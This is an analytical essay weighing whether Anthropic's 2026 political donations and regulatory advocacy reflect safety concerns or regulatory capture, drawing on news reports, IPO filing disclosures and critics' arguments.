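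Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, and Dario Amodei published a rebuttal that aligned Anthropic with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

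Conservative criticism grew in September 2026, the same month Sam Altman backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. In a column for The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the commentator Erick Erickson told AI companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The next day, the New York Post reported that some members of Congress saw Anthropic's safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the paper that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

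Critics of the technology industry have made similar points. Molly White told NPR in June that the fight between the two political networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Leading the Future had the most to gain from the charge but seems to have said little about the gift itself. When the Washington Examiner asked about Amodei's personal $1 million donation in July, the network's spokesperson talked about its own "clear, positive, and proactive agenda". The network's sharpest attack came during the Bores race, when Josh Vlasto accused Anthropic of funding "dark-money groups".

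### How regulatory capture works

A company captures regulation when it gets the rules, or the people who enforce them, to serve its interests instead of the public's. Erickson's column, which also ran as The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once decided which American airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, a major airline on the main national routes. The existing airlines had to obey the board, but it also protected them from new competitors.

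Anthropic's leaders could sincerely fear dangerous AI and still prefer the safety rules that suit Anthropic best, so regulatory capture doesn't require anyone to lie. This makes their sincerity a weak defence, and looking at what the rules do is more useful.

None of the three state frontier laws requires a company to get a licence before it releases a model, so newcomers can enter the market without the kind of permission that airline regulation requires.

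If the state rules protected large AI companies from start-ups, other large companies would probably have supported them too. But Birnbaum reported in February that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules, and Axios called Anthropic "an outlier in the industry". OpenAI could absorb the cost of complying at least as easily as Anthropic, so its opposition until the spring of 2026 suggests it did not see the state laws as a valuable barrier to competition.

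The charge is more plausible if the rules help Anthropic in particular. Anthropic already followed most of the practices that SB 53 requires, so a competitor that did not would have more to change. But having to write and publish a safety framework would hardly slow down OpenAI or Google.

Like the trade group head Adam Kovacevich, Sacks also gave Anthropic too much credit for laws that state legislators wrote.

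### Who would pay for the rules

Anthropic answered the charge in its February announcement, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. In its October 2025 rebuttal, Anthropic had pointed out that SB 53 spares smaller companies, and that damaging start-ups would make no sense because many of them are its customers.

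The reply about smaller companies is largely right, because a start-up that builds a product on Claude or trains its own small model would fall far below the thresholds in the state laws.

The reply about scrutiny is true, but it does not rule out self-interest, because a company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more relative to their revenue. In a hypothetical example, if compliance cost every large developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while one with $500 million, New York's threshold, would spend 2%. The rules could therefore give the biggest companies a small advantage over a challenger that had just crossed the threshold, but they would give Anthropic almost no advantage over OpenAI or Google.

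Anthropic's wider agenda affects its competitors more. This table covers the state laws and the measures Anthropic proposed in June and July.

| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely effect on Anthropic's competitive position |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Slightly better, because it already does much of this |
| Regular outside evaluations | Developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Little change against its biggest competitors |
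| Power to block dangerous models | Any covered developer, especially one that publishes its models' weights | Uncertain, and risky under a hostile government |
| Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | American suppliers and Chinese AI developers | Better |
| Action against distillation | Developers that train on other companies' models without permission | Better |

Export controls would deny Chinese competitors the chips they need, and might leave more chips for American buyers such as Anthropic. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product more directly, because it would stop competitors from cheaply copying what Claude can do. Anthropic has a respectable national security argument for both measures, and it has given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. But these measures give more reason to suspect a commercial motive than the transparency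 rules do.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry about regulators being able to block releases. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but a company that has published its weights cannot take them back. A cautious regulator would therefore have to stop an open-weight model before release. Rules that only require disclosure do not create this problem.

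Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public supports its claim that it would bear real costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company warns that the rules it has advocated could increase its compliance burdens or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Sacks's theory predicts the opposite. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal penalties, so the statement deserves more weight than a blog post. However, the passage comes from the risk factors section, where companies list almost anything that might go wrong and have no reason to mention how regulation might help them.

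Another passage suggests a commercial reason for Anthropic to want mandatory transparency. The company told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If every large developer had to publish the same information, Anthropic's openness would no longer put it at a disadvantage. This motive is self-interested but fairly harmless, since the public would learn more about all the companies.

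### What the gift cost

The size of the donation is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because $40 million is a large sum in AI politics but a small one for Anthropic. It was more than Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz or the Brockmans had given Leading the Future by the end of June. The first $20 million alone was nearly 13 times the $1.56 million Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One cited by Michigan Public. But Campaign Legal Center put Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion in September. The two gifts come to about 0.004% of that, so even a tiny commercial benefit would repay them.

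The political harm to Anthropic may have been greater. In October 2026 the company warned investors that its public positions and advocacy had attracted criticism from "influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences. Its open disputes with Washington included the Pentagon's supply-chain label and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), reported that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior".

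It is hard to say how much of this the donation caused. Sacks attacked Anthropic before the gift, and Digital Journal reported in February that some people in Trump's Washington already disdained the company for its focus on safety. Late that month Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", but the immediate quarrel was over military use of its models. In September Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel", but the two also had a private dinner that month and reportedly discussed AI regulation. The gifts probably made a bad relationship somewhat worse.

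Even so, a company that cared only about short-term profits would probably have kept quiet. Anthropic was selling to federal agencies, needed the government's goodwill on export licences and visas, and could have left politics to its employees. It may have expected a longer-term return, since Democrats were likely to gain seats in November and many of them wanted AI rules. But it could not have known in February that the Democrats would win both chambers, and Public First Action spent much of its effort praising Republicans.

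### Whether Anthropic bought a reputation cheaply

In April 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic's money could not go to elections and described Public First Action as perhaps "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". The comment was about the group's strength, but the article also suggests a charge against Anthropic, that for two months it had taken credit for standing up to Leading the Future without paying for a single campaign advertisement.

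Lansing made a broader version of this argument on October 28, 2026, saying that talking openly about AI's dangers and supporting laws such as SB 53 is good publicity because it makes Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

Early news coverage flattered Anthropic, and the company did not correct it. But the ban on contributions from federal contractors explains why Anthropic restricted the money, so we need not assume that it wanted easy praise.

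If Anthropic wanted to improve its reputation, it got little for its money. Valerie Foushee's opponent used the company's name against her, and Micah Lasher promised on election night to take no cues from either AI company. Anthropic got much of the blame for buying elections, although its money was legally barred from influencing them. In September the New York Post was still calling Public First Action a super PAC, two months after Anthropic had publicly stated this restriction.

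The gift may have improved Anthropic's image more among people who already worried about AI, including researchers it hoped to hire and businesses that want a cautious supplier, but there is no published measurement of this benefit.

### Objections that do not depend on motive

Some critics object whether or not Anthropic was sincere. On September 29, 2026, Campaign Legal Center called for overturning the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited amounts on elections. Anthropic's restriction addresses only part of the center's objection, because the center also criticises lobbying by wealthy industries.

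Michael Beckel of Issue One told NPR in June that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes laws. Matt Sledge wrote in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the AI networks might simply want to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", and that a few allies who can stop regulation may be as useful as allies who can pass it. This last point fits Leading the Future's interests better than those of a group that wants new laws.

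Anthropic's best defence is that its opponents were already spending. If it had stayed out, politicians would have heard mostly from Leading the Future, and Congress might have overridden the state laws with little organised resistance. This is a good reason for a donor to give under the present rules, but it doesn't justify keeping them. A donor could consistently give now while supporting limits on such gifts.

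The more difficult problem is that both sides' money came largely from people in the AI industry, who could therefore choose which questions politicians argued about. In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, two leaders of the campaign group Make the Road Action called for a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies. Neither was among Anthropic's four aims in February. A voter mainly worried about losing a job to AI could reasonably feel that neither network represented them.

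### Comparing its conduct with the two readings

Most of what Anthropic did is consistent with either motive. The table gives the most natural explanation under each.

| What Anthropic did | If it mainly wanted an advantage | If it mainly wanted safer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet about the restriction until April | It enjoyed credit for a fight it was not funding | It let its ally look stronger |
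| Gave another $20 million in July and stated the restriction | It wanted to keep its influence over the group | It still valued the group's work once the confusion had cleared |
| Supported state laws that bind it | It already met most of their requirements | It wanted to make voluntary practices compulsory |
| Asked for a government power to block models | Hard to explain | It no longer thought transparency was enough |
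| Circulated a draft bill weaker than its own framework | It wanted lenient federal rules in place of state ones | It thought a stronger bill could not pass |
| Told investors in October that it would keep advocating regulation | It had to disclose the risk | It accepted that regulation might slow its growth |

Of Anthropic's requests, the one for a government power to block models is the hardest to explain as self-interest. Amodei made it on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. That timing weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wanted a law with clear procedures to protect itself from arbitrary orders. When Anthropic announced its second gift on July 21, less than three weeks after getting its models back, it repeated that governments should be able to "slow or block" dangerous models. A company trying only to protect its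 sales would have been unlikely to ask for that from an administration it was suing.

The October bill is the hardest to explain as concern for safety. Anthropic gave a political reason for including preemption, but that reason does not explain why the bill let evaluators certify themselves. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed a stricter rule in their June draft, which required licensed auditors.

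The bill was unfinished, and Anthropic promised to revise parts of it, so the provision may have been a careless mistake. But it would also have benefited Anthropic. The provision supports a different charge from Sacks's. He thought Anthropic wanted heavy rules that would crush smaller companies, while the bill's critics thought its rules were too light on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

Lansing sees a longer pattern of preferring weaker laws, noting that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed the much milder SB 53 a year later. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic objected to SB 1047 in July 2024 but tentatively supported a later version after legislators amended it. This suggests that Anthropic accepts regulation but bargains over how much.

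The donation fits this mixture of motives. Anthropic paid to defend state laws that it could easily comply with and that probably made the public somewhat safer. Its interests and its stated aims both favored the first gift in February, so that gift was a poor test of which mattered more. The October bill was a better test because stronger rules would have cost Anthropic more.

### Why some safety advocates distrust Anthropic

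Many people who want strict AI rules welcomed Anthropic's money, but others fear that the company has too much influence over their movement. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the October leak had put the "safety-promoting frontier lab" on the defensive. Mowshowitz was particularly troubled by Anthropic's negotiating approach. A company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it wants, so legislators could treat a weak draft as the starting point and bargain down. Other advocates would then have to argue for more than the industry's most safety-minded company had requested.

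Some of the distrust is older and concerns the company as a whole. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's argument that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, is weak and opaque. It also relays an allegation that Anthropic used secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropped them only after the public criticised OpenAI for similar ones. These complaints explain why some people sympathetic to Anthropic's goals would not take its motives on trust, but they do not show why it gave to Public First Action.

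Donations from Anthropic's employees add to the company's influence. Transformer counts $5.29 million in employees' gifts to AI-related political groups and candidates, including $790,000 to DREAM NYC, which supported Alex Bores. These are private donations, and employees who backed Bores and Scott Wiener were supporting people likely to regulate their employer. But because the donors all work for Anthropic, their gifts make the movement more dependent on the company's success.

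*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in September that allies of Anthropic had funded organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Organisations with overlapping donors are weaker evidence of broad concern than the same number with separate donors, but the funding does not make their warnings wrong.

So far, dependence on this money has not silenced criticism. Transformer exposed the restriction on Anthropic's gift even though Transformer's main funder has ties to Anthropic executives, and people from Encode, LawAI and AVERI publicly attacked the leaked bill. Public First Action is in a more difficult position. Anthropic has probably supplied around 40% of its money, and the group would risk losing its largest known donor if it campaigned against a bill Anthropic wanted.
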